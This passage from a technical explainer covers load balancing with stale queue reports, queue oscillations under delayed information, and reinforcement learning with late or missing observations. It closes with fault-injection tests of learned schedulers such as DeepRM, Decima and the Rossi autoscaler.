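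The damage from old reports depends on whether decisions share them, as well as on their average age. When Mitzenmacher gave each job a report with its own random age, averaging $T$, every rule that used the reports did much better than when all reports were exactly $T$ old. Jobs that arrived together went to different servers because their reports showed different queue lengths, and some of the reports were almost current. However, when each server updated its own entry on the board at random times, the results resembled those for periodic updates, because all the jobs still used the same board even though its entries differed in age. A test that draws a new random age for every decision will therefore underestimate the harm from an old report that all the decisions share.

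Small trials can also mislead. In another simulation, most jobs followed the two-server rule while some went straight to the shortest posted queue. All reports were 5 units old:

| Share of jobs using the shortest posted queue | Their average time | Average time of other jobs | Average over all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| 1% | 4.67 | 4.96 | 4.95 |
| 5% | 5.06 | 5.06 | 5.06 |
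| 25% | 7.16 | 5.71 | 6.07 |

A company that tried the shortest-queue rule on 1% of its jobs would see them finish about 6% sooner than the rest. If it then extended the rule to a quarter of its jobs, the average time for all jobs would be 23% longer than without the rule. The trial would measure the benefit of using a report that few others act on, and this benefit disappears as more jobs use the rule.

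### Correcting an old report

Dahlin objected that the two-server rule uses only the order of the queues. A server with an empty queue receives the same number of jobs whether the next shortest queue has 1 job or 50. The rule also always compares two servers, although the best number to compare changes as the reports age.

Dahlin's alternative uses the reported queue lengths, the age of the report and an estimate of how fast jobs arrive. With periodic updates, the dispatcher calculates what share of the coming jobs each server should receive for the queues to be equal by the end of the period. It then assigns jobs at random in those proportions. If the servers are equally fast and stay busy, they all finish about the same number of jobs, and the share for server $i$ is

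$$p_i = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{\bar{L} - L_i}{A}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the server's reported queue, $\bar{L}$ is the average reported queue, and $A$ is the number of jobs expected during the period. If the formula gives a server a negative share, that server receives no jobs and the dispatcher recalculates the shares for the others.

For example, suppose one server reports 2 jobs and another reports 8:

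| Jobs expected before the next report | Share for the server with 2 | Share for the server with 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 65% | 35% |
| 200 | 51.5% | 48.5% |

The formula acts like the shortest-queue rule when few jobs will arrive before the next report and like random choice when many will. In Dahlin's simulations, methods of this kind matched the most aggressive rules when reports were fresh and beat existing rules by up to 60% when reports were moderately old. With older reports they still did much better than random choice, and with extremely old ones they avoided the worst failures. They kept nearly all their advantage when the dispatcher had only a modest part of the load information.

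The method requires the dispatcher to know the age of the reports and the arrival rate, and Dahlin warns that wrong estimates can lead to poor performance. In the example, a dispatcher that expects 6 jobs but receives 200 sends all 200 to the first server. A dispatcher that expects 200 jobs but receives 6 does much less harm, because it splits them almost evenly and leaves the queues about as unequal as they were. When the age of a report is uncertain, it is therefore safer to assume that the report is older. Timestamps can also be wrong, as when a stuck sensor's readings arrive marked as new.

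The dispatcher can make a simpler correction by adding its own recent assignments to the old counts. Each time it sends a job to a server, it raises that server's recorded queue by one, and the next report replaces the whole record. In the example, the dispatcher sends the first six jobs to the server with 2 queued jobs, then splits jobs evenly. It doesn't need the arrival rate or the age of the report.

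Mitzenmacher tested this method and found it did better than a rule based on the arrival rate and the time since the last update. TranSend's developers used essentially the same method to stop their oscillations. Islam (2017), in *Network Load Balancing Methods*, simulated it with five servers and an average job length of one second. The shortest-queue rule using only the old counts did better than random choice when updates came every two seconds, but worse when they came every four. Adding recent assignments to the counts made jobs finish much sooner. When updates were very far apart, the method performed about as well as giving each server a job in turn, because it first evens out the recorded queues and then cycles through the servers.

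This correction works fully only if the dispatcher can count all the assignments. If ten dispatchers share the two servers in the example and count only their own jobs, each sends its first six jobs to the same server, which receives 60 jobs instead of the 6 it should get. The method also doesn't record finished jobs until the next report, so until then a server that has stopped working looks the same as a healthy one.

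Even a good estimate of the current queues does not guarantee the best routing. *An approximate analysis of load balancing using stale state information* (2003) shows that, with a very large number of servers, sending each customer to the queue with the shortest expected length does not always minimise the average wait.

### When delay makes queues oscillate

People who choose their own queue can also herd. Pender, Rand and Wesson (2016), in *Managing Information in Queues*, give the example of JFK Medical Center in Florida, whose website at 4:04 pm showed the emergency-room wait as of 3:44 pm. They calculated how old such information can be before the queues oscillate indefinitely.

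In their model, customers arrive at a total rate $\lambda$ and choose between two places. Each place serves everyone present at once, and customers leave at rate $\mu$, so the average stay is $1/\mu$. The "queue" $q_i$ is the number of people at place $i$, and customers see the numbers from $\Delta$ units of time ago. They choose by a logit rule, a standard model in which people usually but not always pick the better option. The number of people at the first place changes at the rate

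$$\frac{dq_1}{dt} = \lambda\,\frac{e^{-\theta q_1(t-\Delta)}}{e^{-\theta q_1(t-\Delta)} + e^{-\theta q_2(t-\Delta)}} - \mu\,q_1(t),$$

and the equation for $q_2$ is the same with the two places swapped. The sensitivity $\theta$ measures how strongly customers prefer the shorter queue. At $\theta = 0$ they ignore the numbers, and at very high values nearly all of them choose the queue that looks shorter. Pender and colleagues set $\theta = 1$, while Novitzky, Pender and colleagues (2019), in *Limiting the Oscillations in Queues with Delayed Information*, allowed any value.

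The queues are in balance when each has $\lambda/(2\mu)$ people. Let $v = q_1 - q_2$ be the gap between them. For small gaps, the logit rule is close to a straight line, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{\lambda\theta}{2}\,v(t-\Delta) - \mu\,v(t).$$

The last term always narrows the gap, because more people leave the longer queue. The other term represents customers reacting to the old gap. If the delay is short, their choices help close the current gap. If it is long, customers keep joining the queue that used to be shorter after it has caught up, which opens a gap in the other direction.

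At the critical delay, the gap swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. To find it, substitute $v = e^{i\omega t}$ and separate the real and imaginary parts:

$$\frac{\lambda\theta}{2}\cos(\omega\Delta) = -\mu, \qquad \frac{\lambda\theta}{2}\sin(\omega\Delta) = \omega.$$

Squaring and adding these equations gives $\omega = \sqrt{\lambda^2\theta^2/4 - \mu^2}$. The first equation then gives the critical delay:

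$$\Delta_{\text{cr}} = \frac{\arccos\!\big(-2\mu/(\lambda\theta)\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda^2\theta^2/4 - \mu^2}}.$$

If $\lambda\theta \le 2\mu$, there is no critical delay and small gaps die out however old the information is. For $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 1$, the formula gives the following values, with delays measured in average stays:

| Sensitivity $\theta$ | Customers who choose a queue shown as one person shorter | Critical delay |
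|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | none |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.17 |

The queues therefore start to oscillate at a shorter delay when customers react more sharply to the numbers. When $\lambda\theta$ is large compared with $\mu$, the critical delay is about $\pi/(\lambda\theta)$, so doubling either the traffic or the sensitivity roughly halves it. When Pender and colleagues solved the equations numerically for $\theta = 1$, the two queues converged with a delay of 0.34 and oscillated indefinitely with a delay of 0.40.

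Doldo and Pender (2022), in *Queues with Delayed Information*, derived the critical delay for a broad family of choice rules, not just the logit rule. They found that, for a given traffic and service rate, the critical delay depends only on how sharply customers respond near the balance point. To apply the formula to a learned router that divides jobs between two servers, a builder could measure how much the share of jobs sent to one server falls when its reported queue grows by one job. If the share falls by $\sigma$, then $2\lambda\sigma$ replaces $\lambda\theta/2$ in the formula. This works only if the router responds smoothly and the servers behave roughly as in the model.

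Periodic updates have a critical interval of their own. Doldo and Pender (2021), in *Queues with Updating Information*, give it for $N$ queues as

$$\Delta_{\text{cr}} = \frac{1}{\mu}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{2}{\lambda\theta/(\mu N) - 1}\right),$$

which applies when $\lambda\theta > \mu N$. For two queues with $\lambda = 10$, $\mu = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, it comes to 0.41. Information that is refreshed every 0.41 units has an average age of only about 0.2, yet it causes oscillations, while information with a constant age of 0.3 does not. Here too, the average age is a poor guide.

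The swings are small just past the critical value and grow as updates become less frequent. Doldo and Pender also derived an equation for the size of the oscillations under periodic updates. With the same values, it gives queues that swing between about 4.4 and 5.6 people when updates come every 0.45 units, between 3.5 and 6.5 at 0.7 units, and between 1.2 and 8.8 at 2 units. The model cannot show how much waiting time the oscillations add, because everyone is served immediately and the total number of people settles at $\lambda/\mu$ whether or not the queues oscillate.

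Telling customers how fast each queue is changing can help. Novitzky and colleagues added the rate of change, multiplied by a weight, to the reported queue length, which amounts to a short-range forecast. With $\lambda = 10$, $\mu = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, a weight of 0.08 raises the critical delay from 0.36 to 0.40 (calculated from their formula). With a weight above 0.2, the queues are unstable at any delay because customers overreact to every change.

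Averaging helps less here than it did with the shop's demand forecasts, because a moving average includes old data. Pender and colleagues showed that queues can also oscillate when customers see a moving average. Many hospitals publish four-hour averages of their waiting times, and an earlier study that Pender and colleagues cite linked this practice to oscillations between American hospitals.

### Long journeys and unequal servers

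Real servers have limited capacity, so an oscillation can leave one idle while customers queue at another. *Randomized Routing to Remote Queues* (He, Yang and Yu, 2025) gives an example with two stations, each 100 minutes from the customers. Each station takes one minute on average to serve a customer, and 1.98 customers set out per minute, so the stations run at 99% of capacity.

Suppose both stations start empty and the dispatcher sends customers to station 1 when the queues are equal. For the first 100 minutes, everyone sets off for station 1, about 198 people. When they start to arrive, the dispatcher switches to station 2 and sends nearly everyone there for the next 100 minutes. Overcrowding then alternates between the stations. Breaking ties at random only postpones the oscillation. In the long run, the average number of customers at the stations and the average wait are both nearly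 three times what they would be without the journey.

Choosing the shorter of two random queues doesn't help here, because there are only two queues. He and his colleagues instead send most customers to the stations at random, in proportion to capacity, and only a small extra fraction to the shortest queue. If this fraction is 2%, a figure chosen here for illustration, about 101 of the 198 customers in a 100-minute period go to the shorter queue and 97 to the other. Under the shortest-queue rule, all 198 would go to one station.

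He and colleagues proved that, with a suitable fraction, the imbalance between stations becomes negligible as the load approaches full capacity, and the stations work almost like a single pooled server. Their proof assumes a fixed number of stations, each with one server, and journeys about as long as the waits. They could not find the exact best fraction, but they worked out how it should scale and proposed formulas for choosing it. Performance should vary little near the best fraction.

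The rule from He et al. ignores past assignments, unlike the correction that Islam tested. He et al. argue that knowing past assignments would help little when journeys are long. Each station in the example finishes about 100 customers in 100 minutes, but random variation typically makes the two stations' totals differ by about 14 (calculated), and no record of assignments can predict that difference. Customers may also ignore the dispatcher's advice. This argument applies to long waits at a few stations, and it does not contradict the gains that Mitzenmacher and Islam found when a dispatcher controlled every job.

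When servers work at different speeds, assigning jobs at random can overload the slow ones even if the system as a whole has spare capacity. If one server can finish 9 jobs per period and another only 1, a random split of 6 arriving jobs gives the slow server 3 on average, and its queue grows without limit. Choosing between two random servers can overload slow ones too. Luo and Zubeldia (2025), in *Load Balancing Policies in Heterogeneous Systems*, studied this problem in a discrete-time model where the dispatcher receives periodic reports. It uses only the ranking of the queues by length, and may adjust the lengths for server speed before ranking them.

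They derived a test that compares the jobs a rule sends to the longest queues with the capacity of the servers behind them. Passing the test guarantees stable queues. They also found that some rules can be unstable at one load and stable at a higher one, so passing a stress test at high load does not guarantee that such a rule will work at a lower load.

For rules that meet a stricter version of the test, Luo and Zubeldia proved that average delay approaches the best possible as spare capacity $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, provided the update interval grows more slowly than $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If spare capacity falls from 1% to 0.01%, for example, the interval may grow by somewhat less than a factor of ten. The theorem does not give a safe interval for any particular load. It describes systems so close to full capacity that their queues are very long compared with the number of jobs arriving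 between updates. In the example with 100 servers at 90% load, 900 jobs arrive between updates, while a server under random routing has only nine jobs on average.

Luo and Zubeldia also designed a family of rules that route jobs at random, weighted by server speed, but skip the longest queues. In their simulations with old reports, well-tuned versions produced shorter delays than the shortest-queue rule with the same amount of communication.

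## Designing a learned policy for late and missing observations

A dispatcher can correct an old queue count by adding the jobs it has sent since the last report. A learned policy can do the same, because its own recent actions are on record even when their results are not yet visible.

Researchers have developed methods for handling late and missing observations mainly for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that retailers use for replenishment policies. After each action, the policy receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing, and the environment moves to a new state, partly at random. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. It usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step into the future. Most such algorithms assume a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities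 of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

### What delay does to a trained policy

A policy that treats an old state as the current one lacks the information it was trained to use. Suppose a cart on a rail should stay at position 0, and each action moves it by a chosen distance. With current readings, if the cart is 10 cm to the right, the best policy moves it 10 cm to the left.

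Now suppose the readings are one step old and a bump pushes the cart 10 cm to the right. The policy reacts one step late and moves the cart back to 0. But the next reading still shows 10 cm, so the policy moves the cart another 10 cm, to 10 cm left of 0. The cart then swings between 10 cm right and 10 cm left forever. If the readings are two steps old, the swings grow to 20, 40 and then 70 cm.

Training with the delay present helps, even if the policy sees only the old reading, because the policy can learn to make smaller corrections. With readings one step old, moving the cart by half the reported distance makes the swings die out, but the cart then takes longer to return after a bump.

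### Adding recent actions to the state

The cart's present position is the old reading plus the movements since then. A policy that receives both can return the cart to 0 without overshooting. In general, if readings are $\Delta$ steps old, the policy receives an augmented state

$$x_t = (s_{t-\Delta},\, a_{t-\Delta},\, \ldots,\, a_{t-1}),$$

which contains the last known state and every action taken since. Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, traces this method to work from the 1980s and 1990s, which showed that it turns the delayed problem back into an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard algorithms can then find the best policy that the delay allows, though this may still earn less than the best policy without delay.

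The drawback is the number of augmented states, which is $|S| \times |A|^{\Delta}$ for $|S|$ original states, $|A|$ actions and a delay of $\Delta$ steps. With 5 actions and a delay of 6 steps, each original state becomes 15,625 augmented ones. A neural network's input grows by only six actions, but the network still has to respond well to combinations of state and actions that may be rare in training.

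The amount of training data does not have to grow this fast, because all the long sequences consist of the same single steps. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) present an algorithm that estimates what each action does in one step and calculates the effect of a sequence from those estimates. They measured its regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy under the same delay.

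According to *Blind Decision Making* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2020), the regret of a standard algorithm on the augmented states grows with $|A|^{\Delta/2}$. The bound Chen and colleagues proved grows with $(\Delta+1)^{5/2}$. For 5 actions, these factors are about equal at a delay of 6 steps (125 and 130), but at 12 steps they are 15,625 and 609. The bounds also contain other terms, so these factors compare only how fast regret grows. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in the hardest problems, every algorithm's regret grows at least with the square root of the delay.

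Computing time is harder to reduce. Finding the best policy under a constant delay is NP-hard in general, even when the effect of each step is known, so no known method solves every case quickly.

A recurrent neural network keeps a running summary of past observations and actions, so the builder does not have to choose how many past actions to include. Alves Neto warns that such networks need more memory and computation to train, and that learning becomes difficult when a reward depends on events far in the past.

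### Late actions and varying delays

A delay can also come after the decision, when a motor or network takes time to carry out a command. Liotet reports that Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht proved in 2003 that constant delays in observing and in acting are equivalent and add up. A robot whose camera lags by two steps and whose motors lag by three therefore needs the same kind of augmented state as one whose camera lags by five.

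If observations are late but rewards arrive immediately, each reward gives a clue about the present state. If choosing an action takes longer than one step, the policy must begin its next decision before finishing the previous one, so its input lacks the latest action.

When delays vary at random, the equivalence can fail. Two late commands may reach a motor in the same step and none in the next, so the builder has to decide what the motor does in each case. Late observations may arrive out of order, so the policy needs the age of its newest reading and enough past actions to cover the longest possible delay. Without a timestamp, the policy can't determine which actions a reading already reflects. For example, a cart position reading of 10 cm might have been taken before or after a 10 cm correction.

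If the maximum delay is known, the builder can make the delay constant by holding every reading until it reaches that age. Liotet trained a policy to control a simulated pendulum with a delay of 10 steps, then used this method to run it with delays of 1 to 9. The policy performed about as well as at 10 steps, so it gained nothing from the fresher readings.

### Predicting the present state

Another approach is to estimate the present state from the old reading and the recent actions, then use a policy trained without delay. If the environment is fully predictable and the model of it is correct, the estimate is exact and the delay does not reduce performance after the first few steps. Prediction corrects only for the reading's age, so any error in the reading carries over to the estimate.

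In a less predictable environment, several present states are possible. Some methods act on the most likely one. Agarwal and Aggarwal instead choose the action with the highest average value over all of them:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid x_t)\, Q^*(s, a).$$

Here $P(s \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the present state is $s$ given $x_t$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally without delay.

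The two methods can disagree. Suppose a robot drives down a corridor towards a doorway at the 7 m mark. Its last position reading, three steps old, was 4 m, and it has since received three commands to move forward 1 m. Its wheels slip one time in ten, leaving it where it was. The chance that it has reached the doorway is $0.9^3$, or 73%. Turning at the doorway earns 10 points, but turning too early damages the robot and loses 50 points.

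If a policy assumes the robot is in its most likely position, it turns and loses 6.3 points on average. Averaging over all possible positions shows that turning is a poor choice. If the robot instead stops for three steps, the delayed readings arrive and show where it is.

The averaging rule wrongly assumes that the policy will have access to the true state from the next step onwards. In the example, it counts one step of waiting when the robot needs three. Where waiting carries a large penalty, this undercount could make stopping look better than it is.

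Agarwal and Aggarwal also proved a limit on how much reward their rule can lose, but the limit is too loose to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1, five actions and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 8,000, although no policy can earn more than 100.

### Imitating a policy trained without delay

A simulator contains the true present state even when the policy in training sees only old readings. Liotet uses this in a method called DIDA, which has four steps:

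1. Train an expert policy without delay.
2. Run the simulator and give a second policy only the old readings and recent actions.
3. At each step, record what the expert would do in the true present state.
4. Train the second policy to predict the expert's action from its own limited input, then repeat from step 2.

The expert controls the simulator only in the first round. The second policy controls it after that, so its training data include the situations its own mistakes lead to. In the pendulum task, Liotet compared DIDA with a version that learned only from the expert's runs. The two performed about equally well at short delays, but at longer ones, up to 20 steps, the simpler version got much worse while DIDA held up better than every other method tested.

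Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, found the same advantage in a version of the shooting game Doom. They trained a small neural network to imitate a scripted player, the teacher. The network chose the teacher's action 98.4% of the time in situations from the teacher's games, but only 88.8% in situations from its own. After they retrained it with 92,725 extra decisions from its own games, labelled with the teacher's choices, it hit 84.8% of its shots, compared with 77.2% for a network given the same number of extra decisions from the teacher's games.

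With a delay of five steps, DIDA also beat the other delayed methods on four simulated robot tasks. It scored much lower than the expert without delay on two of them and slightly higher on a swimming task. Part of the difference came from how the runs began. The simulator chose the first actions at random because no readings had arrived yet. These actions sometimes left a running robot upside down but gave the swimming robot a useful push. Comparing scores with and without delay can therefore mislead if the runs start differently.

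Imitation also doesn't account for how serious each mistake is. In the corridor, the expert turns at 7 m and drives on at 6 m. A policy that perfectly copied these choices in proportion to their probabilities would turn 73% of the time, even though turning loses points on average. The method also needs a policy that works without delay, which can be hard to obtain without a good simulator.

### The loss that remains

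Even the best policy loses some reward if it cannot work out the present state. Suppose there are two equally likely states, each with a different correct action that earns 1 point. A policy that sees the state earns 1 point, while one that has to guess earns 0.5 on average. Chen and colleagues proved that the total loss from delay is at most the sum of such losses over all steps, plus a term for how much the delay changes which situations the policy reaches. Both parts are zero in a fully predictable environment.

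One more step of delay can sharply reduce the reward a policy earns. Chen and colleagues constructed a problem in which the only reward depends on choosing correctly between two states at one moment. With a delay of $d$ steps, the necessary observation arrives just in time and the policy loses nothing, but with one more step it arrives too late and the policy misses the reward half the time.

They also calculated the loss in a less extreme environment with 20 states in a row, where a policy earns a point for each of ten steps it spends in one of the two middle states. Each action moved the state in the intended direction with a probability of 99% in one version and 80% in the other:

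| Constant delay | Points lost, 99% version | Points lost, 80% version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| 2 steps | 0.136 | 0.178 |
| 3 steps | 0.208 | 0.323 |
| 4 steps | 0.212 | 0.328 |

The loss was always larger in the less predictable version, and it barely increased after three steps.

Liotet derived a bound for systems that change smoothly, in which similar states call for similar actions. A policy that imitates an expert perfectly loses at most

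$$\frac{L_Q\, L_\pi}{1-\gamma}\,\sigma_b.$$

$L_\pi$ is the expert's responsiveness, $L_Q$ is how much the total future reward can change when the action changes by one unit, and $\sigma_b$ is the average distance between two possible present states, given the information available to the policy. A less responsive expert may receive slightly less reward when observations arrive on time, but it is easier to imitate when they are late.

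If the state moves by at most $L_T$ per step on average, $\sigma_b$ is at most $2\Delta L_T$, so the bound grows in proportion to the delay $\Delta$. This version is too pessimistic for predictable systems because it treats all movement as uncertainty, including movement the policy could have predicted.

The cart example shows how close the original bound can come to the true loss. Suppose random bumps typically push the cart 1 cm at each step. A policy whose readings are $\Delta$ steps old cannot correct for the last $\Delta$ bumps. These partly cancel, so at best the cart is about $0.8\sqrt{\Delta}$ cm from 0 after each correction, or 0.8 cm for a delay of one step and 1.6 cm for four. Liotet used a similar system to prove that a version of the bound, stated in terms of the standard deviation of the present state, is at most 1.77 times the unavoidable loss (calculated).

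With readings two steps old, the unavoidable error is about 1.1 cm. The policy in this example let the cart swing further and further, and nearly all of its error came from treating the old readings as current.

### Observations that never arrive

Some observations never arrive. Chen and colleagues studied a policy that receives each observation with probability $\lambda$ and knows when one is missing. To learn what an action does, an algorithm must observe the state before and after it, which happens with probability $\lambda^2$. Their regret bound therefore contains a factor that is 1 when 90% of observations arrive, 4 when half do and 100 when 10% do (calculated).

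After training, missing observations also make it harder to track the present state. The Kalman filter is the standard way to estimate the state of a linear system from noisy readings. At each step it predicts the next state, and when a reading arrives it corrects the prediction. Sinopoli and colleagues (2004) showed in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* that the average squared error of the estimate grows without limit if the arrival rate of readings falls below a minimum.

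For a system with one variable, the threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose an undisturbed deviation grows by a factor $a$ per step, as when a balancing pole starts to fall. Each missing reading then multiplies the squared error by about $a^2$. The chance of $k$ missing readings in a row is $(1-\lambda)^k$, so gaps of length $k$ contribute about $\big(a^2(1-\lambda)\big)^k$ to the average. The sum over all lengths is finite only if $a^2(1-\lambda) < 1$, which means

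$$\lambda > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}.$$

| Growth per step | Share of readings that must arrive |
|---|---|
| 5% ($a = 1.05$) | more than 9% |
| 20% ($a = 1.2$) | more than 31% |
| 50% ($a = 1.5$) | more than 56% |
| 100% ($a = 2$) | more than 75% |

If deviations do not grow on their own, as with the cart, there is no such threshold. Where there is one, the estimate may still be good most of the time below it, but rare long gaps produce errors so large that the average error is unbounded. A learned estimator cannot avoid this, because the Kalman filter already has the smallest possible average squared error for a linear system with normally distributed noise.

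The threshold assumes that losses are independent. If they come in bursts, whether the error stays bounded depends on the chance that an outage lasts another step. Suppose a network delivers 90% of readings overall, but each outage has a 90% chance of lasting another step. For a system that grows by 10% per step, $1.1^2 \times 0.9$ is about 1.09, which is above 1, so the average squared error grows without bound. With independent losses, the same system would need only 18% of its readings to keep that error bounded.

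### Slow decisions and old decisions

A policy may act on old information because it decides only occasionally or because its decisions take effect late. Shin and colleagues compared the two in Doom, which advances in 35 steps, or ticks, per second. One version of their network made a new decision about every 8 ticks and repeated the action in between. The other chose a new action every tick, but each action took effect 8 ticks (229 milliseconds) later.

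In a scenario where the player runs down a corridor, the version with old decisions scored 35.1 points lower (95% interval 19.3 to 50.7). In the other scenario, where the player stands in the middle of a room and shoots, its hit rate was 7.8 percentage points higher, but the interval included zero, so the result was inconclusive.

The corridor result does not isolate the effect of old information, because a repeated action is only about four ticks old on average and repeating actions itself affected performance. Compared with deciding every tick, holding each action for four ticks raised the corridor score from 58.8 to 105.2. In the shooting scenario, holding each action for two ticks cut accuracy from 87.1% to 28.3%.

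Shin and colleagues also measured the effect of waiting for a decision separately from the effect of making a worse one. They had the teacher wait for the network's answer, discard it and then act by its own rules. In the shooting scenario, the teacher hit 95.5% of its shots without waiting and 86.8% with waiting, while the network hit 80.0%. Waiting therefore lowered the hit rate by 8.7 percentage points, and the network's poorer choices lowered it by another 6.8. On a second computer, which almost never missed a tick, waiting had no measurable effect, but the poorer choices still lowered the hit rate by 5.6 points. A faster computer would therefore remove the loss from waiting, but reducing the loss from poorer choices would require better training.

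In games a late action can still be useful, but some tasks have a deadline. Shin and colleagues simulated a conveyor belt on which each part passed as good unless a decision arrived within 400 milliseconds. With a perfect inspector, the cost stayed at 0.03 per part for delays of up to 380 milliseconds. From 400 milliseconds, every part passed by default, and the cost was 7.52 per part with either the perfect inspector or the learned one. When the delay averaged 360 milliseconds but varied by up to 50 milliseconds either way, even the perfect inspector was late for 30.4% of parts.

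## Testing a learned controller by injecting defects

Shin and colleagues could measure the harm from late decisions because they set the delays themselves. The same approach, called fault injection, works for other defects. A tester delays, corrupts or withholds a controller's inputs, usually in a simulator, and measures how much worse the controller performs. The result depends heavily on how the tester sets up the comparison, and changing one detail can reverse it.

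### A test procedure

A useful test starts with defects that the system has already had. Operators can measure lag from their logs by comparing the time of each measurement with the time it arrived. For silent defects, they can look at later corrections, such as stock counts and replaced sensors. Five common defects are easy to inject:

| Defect | What the tester does to the input | What to vary |
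|---|---|---|
| Lag | Delivers each reading late | Length of the delay |
| Frozen value | Repeats the last reading with a new timestamp | How long it lasts |
| Dropout | Withholds readings | Share lost and length of gaps |
| Unit change | Multiplies readings by a fixed factor | Which inputs, and for how long |
| Plausible outlier | Substitutes another value from the normal range | Distance from the truth, and how often |

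The sizes of the injected defects should also come from records. Khilji and colleagues set their main lag at ten seconds, based on the 95th percentile of telemetry delays in Borg, Google's cluster manager. Decisions that share a data feed should all receive the same error, as the jobs that shared an old load report did.

Before injecting defects, the tester should check that the controller performs as expected with correct inputs. Each defective run should then be paired with a run of the same episode without the defect. Suppose costs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 50 units, and a defect adds an average of 5 units per episode, with a standard deviation of 10. With thirty pairs, the standard error of the average added cost is 1.8 units. With thirty clean runs and thirty unrelated defective runs, it is 12.9 units, and reducing it to 1.8 would take 1,500 runs of each kind.

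The runs with and without the defect must also stay matched after the controller's actions diverge. If a simulator takes all its random numbers from one sequence, a single extra action can shift every later draw, so the run with the defect gets different customers as well as different readings. Drawing the customer arrivals in advance prevents this.

The tester should then repeat the runs with the controller that operators would otherwise use, injecting the same defects at several sizes. The report should state each controller's degradation and absolute loss. If the best possible cost is unknown, the raw costs still show which controller is better.

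### Three learned schedulers, tested again

Khilji and colleagues followed most of this procedure in June 2026 with three widely cited controllers. DeepRM divides computing resources among jobs, Decima schedules the stages of data-processing jobs, and the Rossi autoscaler adds and removes containers. The team tested each controller with late readings, with a workload that contained more very large jobs, and with small input changes chosen to mislead it. The heavier workload was real, so only the late readings and the misleading changes are input defects.

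This gave nine tests, each with 30 paired runs. Before running each test, they wrote down the size of the disturbance, the statistical test and their prediction that the learned controller would degrade more than a simpler comparator. Seven of the nine predictions failed.

The table shows the comparator's result minus the learned controller's, so a positive number means the learned controller did better. The comparators came with the controllers' published software.

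| Controller and measure | Undisturbed | Late readings | Heavier workload | Misleading changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRM, job slowdown | +24.5 | +195.7 | +91.8 | +23.6 |
| Decima, completion time | 3% better | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |
| Rossi, cost | −85.8 | +965.1 | −106.0 | −91.0 |

A prediction counted as confirmed if the learned controller performed worse than its comparator. This criterion compares the controllers' performance under the disturbance, not how much each one degraded. Both confirmed predictions concern the Rossi autoscaler, which was already 85.8 units behind its comparator without any disturbance. The misleading changes affected only the learned controller, so they worsened its result by just 5.2 units (calculated).

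The misleading changes altered many decisions but did little harm. They changed DeepRM's preferred action in 69.8% of states and Rossi's in 20.9% of steps. Khilji and colleagues suspected that DeepRM suffered little because it usually had several equally good actions to choose from. But when they retrained it with three visible choices instead of ten, the changes did no detectable extra harm, so the reason remains unknown.

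### Why the failed predictions do not show robustness

The Rossi autoscaler led by 965 units under lag mostly because it was compared with a simple threshold rule that performed poorly. The rule adds containers when load is high and removes them when load is low. With readings ten seconds old, it kept reacting to load that had already changed. It swung between the minimum and maximum number of containers, and demand repeatedly rose to about three times the capacity of the running containers.

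The lead over the Kubernetes-style controller was only 23 units. This controller changes the number of containers in proportion to the load, ignores differences of less than 10%, and waits 300 seconds before removing any containers. Its cost was 54 units higher than the threshold rule's with current readings but 942 units lower with late ones (calculated from the two sets of results).

Khilji and colleagues attribute the Kubernetes-style controller's stability to its tolerance and waiting period, but their results suggest that the waiting period was unnecessary. When they set it to zero, the Rossi autoscaler's lead under lag fell from 62 units to 12 at a target utilisation of 40%, and the Kubernetes-style controller moved ahead at 50%.

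Under lag, DeepRM's lead over a rule that packs jobs onto machines depended on how the test software handled outdated actions. The software replaced the packing rule's outdated choices with no action in 68.6% of steps. When it replaced them with the choices of a simple first-fit rule instead, DeepRM's lead shrank by about 63%. An injector therefore has to handle outdated actions the same way the real system does, or its results will include errors that the injector itself introduced.

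Whether Decima beat a comparator that never reassigns machines depended on the size of the lag. At the main setting, Decima was better in all 30 runs, by 24% to 40%. At a quarter of that lag, the comparator was significantly better overall and won 24 of the 30 runs. The tests used new random delays at each setting, so they cannot show where between the two settings the ranking changes. A tester can avoid this problem by drawing one set of delays and scaling it to each setting.

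At the main setting, Decima beat a stronger scheduler that gave priority to the job with the least work left, both with and without disturbances. Decima's best-known result, a 21% improvement over tuned rules on a real cluster, could not be checked because the published software lacks those rules. Decima's lead over the best conventional scheduler in that software was 3.0%.

The Rossi result also reversed depending on whether the autoscaler kept learning during the test. In online evaluation, where it did, it beat the threshold rule by 965 units under lag. In frozen evaluation, where learning stopped before the test, it finished 233.7 units behind the same rule. But the frozen version already performed badly with current readings, when its cost was 608.9 compared with 204.1 for the online version, so its loss under lag is weak evidence about the effect of lag itself. Builders should test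 the version they plan to deploy.

For these reasons, Khilji and colleagues do not conclude that learned controllers tolerate bad inputs. They also note that the simulators omit much of what happens in real data centres, such as programs competing for the same hardware.

The choice of cost measure can also hide problems. Rossi's cost gives service quality a weight of 0.90, resources 0.09 and changes to the number or size of containers 0.01. With correct readings, the learned controller made about 1,500 such changes per run, compared with 56 for the threshold rule. Raising the weight on changes to 0.30 increased the threshold rule's lead from 99 to 487 units. The winner stayed the same in every test, but an operator who pays for each change would want to see the number of changes separately.

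### Natural and worst-case defects

The ten-second lag is a natural defect, meaning it occurs in ordinary operation. A worst-case defect is the most harmful error possible within a stated limit, such as two degrees either side of the true temperature. Tests with natural defects estimate the damage to expect in service, while worst-case tests give an upper bound on it, which matters most if an attacker can alter the inputs or a single failure would be very expensive.

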